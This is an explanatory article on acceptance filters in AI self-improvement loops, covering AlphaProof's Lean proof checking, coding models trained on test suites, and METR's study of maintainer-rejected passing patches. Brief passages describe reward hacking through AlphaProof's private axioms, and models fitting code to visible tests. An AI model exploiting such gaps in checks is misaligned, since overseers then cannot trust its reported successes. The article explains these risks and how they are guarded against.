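# Verifier-filtered and human-filtered acceptance in AI self-improvement loops

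## What is an acceptance filter in a self-improvement loop?

Self-improvement is a family of training methods in which an AI model learns from its own outputs. A language model writes many answers to a set of problems, an acceptance filter separates the good answers from the bad, and engineers train the model further on the good ones. The improved model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The main appeal is lower cost, because people who can write solutions to hard mathematics or programming problems are scarce, while a model can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows.

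An acceptance filter is the part of a self-improvement loop that separates good outputs from bad ones. The filter can be a program, such as a test suite run on code the model has written, or people who choose, rate or just use the outputs. Because the model trains only on outputs that pass, the filter determines what counts as improvement in that loop.

### Generate, filter, train

Each round of the loop has three steps. The generator, which is the model being trained, writes several outputs for each prompt. The acceptance filter keeps some of them and discards the rest. Engineers then fine-tune the generator on the kept outputs, adjusting its parameters to make those outputs more probable.

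In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran this loop on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. A program marked each solution 1 or 0, and the models trained only on those marked 1. Models trained on these solutions improved more than models trained on human-written ones, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

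Changing only the filter can change how much a model improves. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) had a small model (4 billion parameters) write eight solutions to each of 7,473 school word problems, nearly 60,000 in all. A filter that checked only the final answer against the known one kept 46,836. A stricter filter, which also recomputed the arithmetic in each solution and looked for contradictory values, kept 30,983. After five rounds, the model scored 85.8% on unseen problems with the first filter and 91.0% with the second. With no filter and one randomly picked solution per problem, its score fell from 80.5% to 73.2%. These results come from one small model on one kind of problem, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over.

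Zhang describes the stricter filter in that experiment as recomputing every arithmetic step it can read, but the rule in the method section requires only 80% of those steps to be right. A solution with no readable arithmetic passes that check automatically. The rule as written determines what the model trains on, so the training data can include solutions with one wrong sum in five.

### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

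The simplest version of the loop is rejection sampling, which means generating many outputs, discarding those that fail the filter, and training on the rest. Suppose the generator produces an output y with probability p(y) and the filter accepts a share A of its outputs. Then each item in the kept set is y with probability p(y)/A if y passes the filter, and zero if it fails. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves a version of this as a lemma. Filtering therefore removes failures without changing the relative proportions of the outputs that pass. If a generator writes recursive solutions three times as often as it writes loops, and both always pass, the kept set will hold three recursive solutions for every loop.

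At an acceptance rate of A, the loop draws 1/A outputs on average for each one it keeps. A rate of one in 200 requires an average of 200 draws per kept output, which takes a lot of compute. At a rate of zero the method stops working, because a prompt with no accepted output contributes nothing to training.

Expert iteration avoids part of this difficulty by adding a search between the generator and the training. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a grid. Their generator, the apprentice, was a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. For a large set of positions they ran a tree search, the expert, which simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing a move and so found better moves than the network alone. They trained the network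 to imitate the search, then used the trained network to steer the next search towards promising moves. With a trained network guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

The two methods therefore differ in where the training target comes from. Rejection sampling trains the generator on its own successful attempts, and expert iteration trains it on the moves of a stronger player built around it. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a model proposes its own problems and an interpreter, the program that runs code, supplies the right answers. According to the paper, its loop and expert iteration share only the basic steps of generating, filtering and retraining.

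Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), this DeepMind system uses tree search in the same role. The rules of chess, shogi or Go, rather than a person, scored each finished game as −1, 0 or +1, and training taught the network to match the search's moves and predict that score. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to language models, crediting expert iteration as an inspiration. They had a model write out its reasoning on each question and kept the reasoning that ended in the known answer. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, their model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times its size. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, follows the same approach, with a proof checker as the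 acceptance filter.

STaR had no search, and after some rounds the model stopped solving new problems because it learned nothing from its failures. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as though the model had found it without the hint. This raised accuracy in their tests. But when Singh and colleagues tried this method in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer cannot tell from sound ones.

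### Pass or fail as a weight

Most current systems use reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward steers the training, and at first sight this looks like a different method. When the reward is only pass or fail, it is a close relative of rejection sampling. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show this by writing a whole group of algorithms as one update. For a question x, the model with parameters θ writes M answers y₁ to y_M, and the parameters then move by

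θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

Here π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ, the gradient ∇log π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes this answer more probable, and η is the step size. The algorithms differ only in the weight Zᵢ they give each answer. An answer with zero weight has no effect on the update, and a negative weight makes the answer less probable.

Suppose a model writes eight functions to sort a list, and five pass the tests. The table shows the weights for three common algorithms. REINFORCE is the classic method from 1992, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for its R1 model. In the table, p is the probability that a single answer passes.

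| Algorithm | Weight on each of the five that pass | Weight on each of the three that fail | What training increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, reward 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | p |
| Rejection sampling | 1.6 | 0 | close to log p |
| GRPO | about 0.77 | about −1.29 | close to arcsin √p |

The function in the last column affects how much weight each question gets. The slope of log p is 1/p, so under rejection sampling a small gain on a question the model gets right one time in ten counts five times as much as the same gain on a question it gets right half the time. All three functions reach their maximum when the model puts all its probability on answers that pass, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to plain p.

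In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that initially averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks. Plain rejection sampling raised the average to 52.3%, GRPO to 56.3%, and rejection sampling with two technical corrections to 56.1%. The researchers attribute GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE largely to its skipping questions on which every attempt failed.

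None of these algorithms can distinguish between two answers that both pass. The five working sort functions get identical weights in every row of the table, and would even if one were elegant and another unreadable.

### Programs, people and learned judges

The update works the same way whether the labels come from, in Davis and Recht's words, "crowd workers or a verification engine," but the source makes a large difference to what the labels mean.

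A verifier is a program that accepts an output if it meets a written specification. For example, a proof checker tests a proof against a formal statement, and a test suite runs code against expected results. The answer key in Zhang's experiment is a very small verifier. With a human filter, people decide which outputs to accept. They may be paid raters or people doing their ordinary work, such as a programmer who accepts or ignores a suggestion in a code editor.

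A learned judge falls between a verifier and a human filter. It is a model trained on people's judgements to score outputs in their place, like the reward models behind many chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, a form of rejection sampling in which engineers sample candidate replies, score them with the reward model, and fine-tune on the top ones. It lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models among those trained this way. A learned judge runs automatically, like a verifier, but its scores come from a statistical fit to what people approved of before, not from a written standard. Some loops rely even less on people. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists filters that take a majority vote among the model's own answers or let the model grade itself, and warns that a model in both roles may amplify its own biases.

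Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked these signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other ways of running an output, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They report that the loops with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to use signals near the top of this ranking, but they call this an impression from reading, not a measured law.

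*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how often a judge accepts wrong answers. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, marked solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the answers, and its marks were then compared with the answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, whose mistakes were subtler. GPT-4o mini is a general-purpose model that was prompted to judge, not specially trained for it, but it fills the same place in the loop. Rajput and colleagues make the general point that the training signal depends on what the filter accepts and never on the truth. The loop therefore treats a wrong answer that gets through the same way as a right one.

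### Correctness and human purpose

Even a filter that never errs in judging correctness leaves open whether an output serves its human purpose. An output is correct if it meets the specification. Its human purpose is what a person wanted it for, whether or not the specification includes it. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction when they note that their ranking of signals assumes a target that someone has to choose first.

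The sorting functions show the difference. Suppose the tests run each function on a few dozen lists of numbers and compare the output with the correct order. Three functions fail, one because it drops repeated values, and five pass. A programmer who needs to sort customer orders by date looks through the five and chooses the fourth.

The pass record shows that five functions returned the right order on the test lists. This is solid evidence, and once the tests exist it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It doesn't show whether the functions work on other lists or which of the five is best.

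Her choice also shows that she preferred one function to four others with the same test results, so her reason probably lies outside the tests. Perhaps the fourth was the easiest to read, followed her team's house style, or ran fastest on her data. Her orders arrive almost in date order, and a quicksort that always splits the list at its first element passes every small test but becomes very slow on long lists of that kind, where an insertion sort is quick. The record of her choice does not show which reason applied, and she may simply have taken the first function that looked all right.

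Her choice also does not guarantee what the tests guarantee. If she had picked from all eight functions without seeing test results, she could easily have chosen the one that drops repeated values, because that mistake is hard to spot by reading the code.

The line between the two can also move. Suppose she needs orders with the same date to stay in their order of arrival. Tests on plain numbers cannot check this, because two 7s are indistinguishable. She could write a test that uses whole order records, and the verifier would then reject functions that rearrange orders with the same date. This part of her purpose would now be in the specification, so passing would be slightly better evidence that a function does what she wants.

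Training on the five passing functions makes the generator more likely to write sorting code that works, in whatever mix of styles it already favoured. Training on her pick instead moves the generator towards code like the fourth function, though the loop has no record of why she chose it. The result is called improvement in both cases. When do the outputs a loop keeps carry information about what people want, and when do they show only that a written specification was met?

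## How does the loop run when a proof checker decides?

A proof checker is the strictest acceptance filter in common use, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. An AI system can send it millions of attempts without a mathematician having to read any of them. All the provers described below use Lean, a programming language that can also express theorems and their proofs.

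### What Lean's kernel checks

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal Lean theorem:

```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line is the statement that, given two natural numbers a and b and a proof h that a equals b, b equals a. The second line is the proof, which reverses the equality in h.

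Lean treats a statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that a = b implies b = a is a function that takes a proof of a = b and returns a proof of b = a. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, which a program can do. People rarely write these objects, called proof terms, by hand. They write tactics, which are short commands that each close the current goal or replace it with simpler ones. When no goals are left, Lean has a complete proof term, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it.

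The kernel checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust whatever produced it. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which uses Lean to check computer-generated countermodels in algebra, limits the logical trust to the kernel, the definition of the goal and the permitted axioms. The search programs may miss a proof or submit a broken one, but they can't get a false theorem accepted. This suits a self-improvement loop, because the generator is a model that produces mostly failures.

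A loop that uses Lean as its filter needs a rule about which axioms it allows. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean comes with three that mathematicians commonly accept, but a file can declare more, and a file that declares the theorem itself as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Extra axioms can also have legitimate uses. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that produces Lean theorems about how many solutions a logical formula has, runs part of its checking as compiled code. Each such run adds an axiom, so the result also depends on trusting the Lean compiler.

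The kernel takes the statement as given. If someone types the wrong theorem and proves it, Lean accepts the proof.

### How AlphaProof trains

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. AlphaProof's generator is a neural network with 3 billion parameters that reads Lean's display of the current goals and known facts, then suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

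The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, going through the data roughly 50 times. They left all Lean code out of this stage so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the problems they would later test it on.

The network then learned Lean from Mathlib, a large, community-maintained library of formal mathematics. The team extracted about 300,000 steps from its human-written proofs, each pairing a proof state with the tactic the author used there, and trained the network to choose the same tactics. This took about 10 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

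Unlike a game-playing system, which can start every game from the same opening position, a prover needs a supply of statements to prove, and people have formalized only a tiny fraction of the problems written in ordinary language. The team therefore next trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to translate such problems into Lean. Lean experts wrote formal versions of about 2,500 problems and spelled out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with those 50, generated reasoning for the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

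To get more training examples, the team ran a smaller self-improvement loop inside the large one. The translator repeatedly translated problems that already had a trusted formal version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Translations that passed went into the next round of training, and the set grew to about 70,000 examples. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so if AlphaProof can prove both versions separately, the translation passes even if it is about something else. Limiting the compute presumably makes this rare for hard problems, but the experts' problems included some at the pre-algebra level.

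The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem. To measure its accuracy, a panel of about three Lean experts examined one translation each of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 50 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. They judged 60% of the olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam ones correct. Among the olympiad problems, accuracy was highest in algebra (81.3%) and lowest in combinatorics (33.3%). With only 50 problems, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The share of faithful statements among the 80 million may differ, because the experts saw translations that had come through a selection procedure, while the training set grew as the translator improved and so probably includes the work of weaker versions.

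In the main training stage, a scheduler picks a statement and a random draw decides whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it, with even odds. Disproving a statement means proving its negation. AlphaProof then builds a search tree in which the root is the statement, each branch is a tactic, and each node is the state Lean returns after running that tactic. At a new node the network samples six tactics. The search discards those that fail in Lean and merges those that lead to the same state. To decide where to look next, the search starts at the root and at each state s follows the tactic a with the highest value of

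Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Here Q(s,a) is high when the tactic appears to lead to a short proof, π(a|s) is the probability the network gives the tactic, N(s,a) counts how often the search has already tried it, and c(s) sets the weight on exploration. The rest of the formula, apart from Q, favours tactics the search has rarely tried. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which almost removes the effect of the network's probabilities on this choice. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets a factor of 0.997, and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.966. The network therefore steers the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of the steps remaining.

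Each tactic gets a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score. For example, a proof that starts by splitting the goal into two parts that take two and five more steps scores −6, rather than the −8 it would get if every step counted. According to Hubert and colleagues, this encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

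The search ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or disproof, or when the compute budget for that attempt runs out. Only successes reach the training data, while failed attempts just update the scheduler's records. Each training batch draws 90% of its examples from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from the Mathlib steps. This fixed share of human data may also help keep the loop stable. The network learns to imitate the tactics in these proofs and to predict the score from each state. The −1 per tactic affects the network's choice of tactics through the search, which favors short proofs that the network then imitates, as in other forms of expert iteration. REINFORCE would instead use it to weight the tactics directly during training.

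Every proof and disproof also goes through a final check outside the search. The standard Lean program runs a file containing the full statement and the proof, and an extra command confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The search environment contains two private bookkeeping axioms, one that closes goals the search has set aside and one that turns a statement into its negation. Either could "prove" false statements if a tactic used it, which would be reward hacking. The team made the axioms private to discourage this, and the final check rules it out.

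When search can't solve a problem, a copy of AlphaProof trains on that one target, a method called test-time training. Gemini writes variants of the target, including simpler versions, generalizations and possible intermediate results, after being prompted with examples from a set of 791 problem-variant pairs. A program adds more variants by systematically changing the hypotheses and goals. Repeating this on the most promising variants for up to 15 cycles produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. The same training loop then runs on the target and its variants until AlphaProof proves the target or the compute runs out.

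### Results and compute

The team tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized by hand. One was miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems with 244 in its test half. The others were 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and 189 Putnam problems kept out of training.

| Compute per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
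| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in Hubert and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, scored 88.9% on miniF2F and 5.3% on the Putnam problems. The miniF2F scores are only roughly comparable, because Hubert and colleagues had corrected errors in their copy of the benchmark. AlphaProof was much weaker at combinatorics than at other subjects. With the largest budget, it solved 20.3% of the IMO combinatorics problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems.

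At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than contestants get.

Several of the problems, such as "find all functions that...", asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on the first problem and 98% on the second, but only 7% on the sixth.

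The main training stage used about 80,000 TPU days, and translating the problems used about 100,000. Test-time training at the largest budget averaged 500 TPU days per problem, or 129,000 for the 258 IMO problems. The team acknowledges that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### Who decides at each stage

People, models and the kernel each decide different things in this process.

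| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which text and Lean proofs to learn from first | People, who wrote them and chose them |
| Which problems to start from | People |
| How to express each problem in Lean | A model trained on experts' translations |
| Which statement to attempt next | A formula applied to AlphaProof's own record |
| Whether to prove or disprove it | Chance |
| Which tactics to try | The network and the search |
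| Whether a proof enters the training data | The kernel, with the axiom check |
| What makes one proof better than another | People, who set the reward of −1 per tactic |
| Which variants to train on for a hard problem | Gemini and a program |
| How to express the 2024 IMO problems in Lean | Lean experts |
| How many points the solutions earned | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |

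People therefore decide many things before the loop starts and after it ends, but while it runs they decide nothing about individual outputs and influence it only indirectly. Every statement uses definitions from Mathlib, so every proof depends on how people defined concepts such as prime numbers and continuous functions. The 10% share of Mathlib steps also keeps people's proof style in the training data.

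Nothing in the other 90% rewards a proof for being readable. The reward depends on the number of tactics but not on how long or tangled each one is, so training gives no incentive for a clearer proof when one with fewer tactics passes. Hubert and colleagues print some of AlphaProof's proofs in a supplement, including one of a Putnam problem from 2000 in which the variables have names like `and` and `from'`. Many of its lines pack several results into one dense expression, and it would be little help to a mathematician who wanted to understand why the theorem is true.

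### Why a mistranslated problem still counts

Judging by the accuracy figures, a large share of the 80 million statements differ in meaning from the original problems. Hubert and colleagues did not treat this as a serious problem for training. They argue that every translated statement is a valid formal problem, even if mistranslated, and that AlphaProof can learn from trying to prove or disprove it.

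Suppose the original problem asks for a proof that the square of every odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. If the translator drops "odd", the statement becomes false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with 2, whose square leaves a remainder of 4. If the translator writes "divided by 4", the statement is true but easier. The kernel accepts both the disproof and the easier proof, and both enter the training data just as a proof of the original would.

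This works because the loop trains a skill, and a system can practise finding counterexamples on a mistranslated problem as well as on a faithful one. The IMO results support this, since AlphaProof needed that skill to eliminate wrong answers. Its scores on the hand-formalized benchmarks also rose throughout the main training stage, so what it learned carried over to carefully written problems. It is harder to tell how much better it would have done if trained only on faithful statements, because the team had no large set of them for comparison.

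The same team was much stricter about the problems it used for testing. They corrected miniF2F statements that were false or had contradictory hypotheses, and Lean experts formalized the 2024 IMO problems by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translator translated three of the five non-geometry problems correctly. A mistake in a training problem does little harm, but a mistake in a test problem, or in a theorem somebody wants to prove, makes the result misleading. AlphaProof's training data is therefore good evidence that its proofs are correct but weak evidence that they answer the questions people asked.

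### What "interesting" means to the scheduler

The scheduler that chooses statements, which the paper calls the matchmaker, uses AlphaProof's own results to give priority to "interesting" ones. According to the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, a statement gets a weight of 1 if AlphaProof has attempted it fewer than eight times, or if its recent attempts include both successes and failures. The weight falls to 0.1 if AlphaProof keeps failing, and to 0.001 once it has proved the statement 12 times in a row. A statement that AlphaProof has disproved gets a weight of 0, and the matchmaker never chooses it again.

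AlphaProof learns little from statements it always proves and gets no training data from those it never proves, so it makes sense to focus compute on the statements in between, where practice helps most. Hard statements also get more search. The number of simulations per attempt starts at 250 and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to a cap of 16,000.

But the weight measures how hard a statement is for the current network, not how much people care about the mathematics. A famous open conjecture would drop to 0.1 after eight failures, the same as a garbled translation that happened to be hard to settle. A pointless piece of algebra that AlphaProof solves half the time would keep a weight of 1. The weight also changes as the network improves. Hubert and colleagues use "interestingness" in its ordinary sense at the end of their paper, where they call giving AI a sense of mathematical taste,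 interestingness or beauty "a fascinating open research question".

### From hand-picked statements to the provers of 2026

An earlier Lean prover, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with a method it called statement curriculum learning, depended on people to choose the problems. OpenAI identified two obstacles to copying the success of game-playing systems. First, a game has a limited number of legal moves, while a proof step can involve any mathematical expression, so the possible steps are infinite. OpenAI dealt with this by having a language model propose the steps. Second, a game-playing system can play against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate, but a prover that faces a statement far beyond its ability has no obvious way to come up with easier ones.

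For *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), OpenAI collected statements by hand, without proofs, ranging from easy to about as hard as the miniF2F problems. The prover searched for proofs, trained on those that Lean accepted and tried again. After eight rounds it reached 41.2% on miniF2F, against a previous best of 29.3%. The paper also reports that repeated training beat spending the same compute on search alone. Hubert and colleagues credit the same method with 36.6% on the test half of the benchmark.

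AlphaProof kept the basic design but mostly replaced the hand-made curriculum with 80 million translations and a formula for choosing among them. The curriculum from OpenAI's project is still among the approximately 3,500 hand-formalized problems in AlphaProof's training set.

The provers of 2026 rely even less on people to pick individual problems, and they also learn from failed attempts, which AlphaProof discarded. For *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 1.77 million Lean statements and 6.86 million verified proofs. Some statements came from public Lean collections, and a model translated others from mathematical text that a program found on web pages and in code repositories. When a proof fails, OProver uses Lean's error messages and similar verified proofs to try to repair it. The repairs become training examples, and newly verified proofs join the collection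 that OProver searches. Reinforcement learning concentrates on theorems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, which is close to AlphaProof's idea of an interesting statement.

Training on repairs makes the filter less strict than it looks. OProver stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof, so each sequence of attempts contains at most one accepted proof. The training set has 280,000 repair examples from 164,000 sequences, so at least 116,000 of the examples must teach the model to produce an attempt that Lean rejected. These attempts may still be useful steps towards a proof.

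Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, pair a failed proof with a correct one that the same prover found for the same problem, so Lean has checked every corrected proof. They then have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the reasoning that leads from the failed proof to the correct one, and train the prover on both the reasoning and the corrected proof. Lean does not check the reasoning. The approach works partly because failures are repetitive. Three kinds of error message accounted for about 52% of one prover's failures on miniF2F, so a repair learned on one problem often applies to others.

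OProver's score on miniF2F rose with each round of training, though unevenly. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 79.5% to 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% over three rounds, and the 32-billion version went from 84.7% to 88.1% and 93.3% over two. The larger version solved only 11.3% of 672 Putnam problems.

The gains tailed off more clearly in *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a prover trained on olympiad-style problems to optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. On a new benchmark of 400 optimization problems, the original model solved 32% when given 32 attempts at each. After two rounds of expert iteration it solved 50%. The first round brought the largest gain, and later rounds added less and less. Li and colleagues suggest that the first round mostly helped with easy and moderate problems, and that the remaining problems needed long proofs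 with little room for error. Unsolved problems also produce no new training data. AlphaProof's test-time training is one way to address this, since it creates easier problems related to a hard one.

Li and colleagues also found that training on correct proofs can make a prover worse. They trained the model directly on proofs machine-translated into Lean from two textbooks, on convex and real analysis, and its score on the optimization benchmark fell. The model had learned to write steps in the textbooks' style that Lean accepted but that did not bring the proof closer to completion. In one of their examples, the goal is to show that a sum of terms of the form u log(u/v) − u + v is never negative. Lean accepts a step that splits off the v terms, which are easy to prove nonnegative, but the remaining part can be negative, so the proof can't be finished.

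They responded by training the model to prefer steps that led to a finished proof over legal steps that did not lead to one within the search budget. This change and a second one, which gave less weight to text to which the original model assigned very low probability, raised the score from 50% to 55.25%. The kernel could only check whether steps were legal, so they had to judge usefulness by whether their own search had succeeded, as AlphaProof's scheduler does to identify interesting statements.

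## Does a test suite check correctness or repeat its author's judgement?

Most software has no formal specification that a proof checker could use, so the loops that train models to write code use test suites instead. Running a test is as mechanical as checking a proof, but the test's inputs and expected results depend on its author's judgement of what the code should do and where it might go wrong.

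### From a project's history to a training task

Coding tasks for training mostly come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A user who finds a bug in a project files a report, known as an issue. A programmer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it in a pull request, often with new tests. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reviews the patch and may merge it into the project.

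The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI turned this history into training tasks for Beam, a coding model with about 500 billion parameters. An AI agent takes the project as it was before a change, works out how to install and run it, and writes a verifier for the change. The team then runs the verifier before and after applying the original programmer's patch. The verifier must fail before the patch, pass after it, and catch patches that break things that used to work.

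During training, Beam receives a description of the problem and the old code, but not the tests. It edits the code and submits a patch, and a separate environment applies the patch and runs the tests. Beam is trained with reinforcement learning, so a patch that passes earns a reward instead of being added to a set of accepted patches. Over four weeks, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks of all kinds.

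Other developers do much the same. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 such environments, drawn from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the DeepSWE model's only training reward was verified task completion.

An earlier system, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), used the same history without running any tests. It selected training tasks from about 11 million merged pull requests. The model received a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of its patch matched the text of the merged one, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. This avoided running real projects, many of which are hard to set up. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of the issues in a standard benchmark.

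This reward almost literally repeats the author's judgement. Suppose a program crashes when a customer has no address. The original programmer fixed it by adding a check to the function that prints address labels, and the model adds a check where the program loads the customer's record. Both patches may stop the crash, but the model gets a low reward because their texts have little in common. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work equally well. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the average reward was still about zero at the end of training because programmers fix the same problem in so many ways. Tests allow much more variation, since any patch that produces the expected results can pass.

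### Tasks made by deleting features

Like AlphaProof, a coding model learns little from tasks it can already solve, and as it improves, it becomes able to solve most tasks taken from project histories. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this happening to a model built for the company's code editor. Cursor responded by choosing and creating harder tasks throughout training, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

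One of Cursor's methods is feature deletion. An AI agent receives a working project with a large test suite and removes a feature so that the rest of the project still works. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests for it provide the reward.

Reflection AI made similar tasks for Beam, and these tend to involve larger changes than bug fixes. After a feature is deleted, the project's remaining tests must pass. A hidden set of tests must fail while the feature is missing and pass once the original code is restored. The team designed these hidden tests to accept other implementations of the feature.

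Feature deletion can produce an almost unlimited number of tasks, but only from features that tests can check. A feature valued for its clear error messages or convenient layout is unlikely to become a task unless somebody wrote a test for those qualities. The people who wanted the feature also take no part at this stage. In Cursor's version, the tests were already in the project, and an AI agent chose which of them would define a task.

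### A partial specification

A Lean theorem can cover every natural number, but a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose the tests for a shop's discount software cover a regular customer, a new customer and a customer with an expired voucher. If the author never thought about a customer with two vouchers, the code can do anything in that case and still pass.

As in the sorting example, tests also don't measure how readable the code is, and a function can pass even if it duplicates one the project already has. Many projects check formatting automatically, but it is hard to write a test for whether a colleague will understand the code next year.

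*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method in which a model plants bugs in code and then learns to fix them. Among the method's limitations, the paper notes that unit tests, which are small tests of individual pieces of code, represent only a subset of real software engineering. The model also sees the tests, so it could write code that fits only those tests. The paper did not observe this, but suggests keeping some tests private in future.

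### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives an issue and the code from before it was fixed, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests.

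METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's per-model counts total 265 patches that had passed the tests, so the other 31 are probably the failed patches it used for a side check.

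The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. Their usual automated checks would not run on such old versions of the projects, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient toward the AI patches.

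Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' test pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. The size of the gap depends on how METR measured it.

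| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the baseline | 24.2 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 |
| scikit-learn patches, adjusted | 18.3 |
| Sphinx patches, adjusted | 23.3 |
| pytest patches, adjusted | 43.1 |

Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large pytest gap may partly reflect that reviewer's strictness. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 47 patches. Even if the true figure were 55%, METR's averages would still imply a gap of about 16 points.

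Patches were rejected for three main reasons. Some did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke other code. The rest had poor code quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's standards. Bugs and breakages are ordinary failures of correctness, and better tests could have caught many of them. The tests mostly did not cover code quality.

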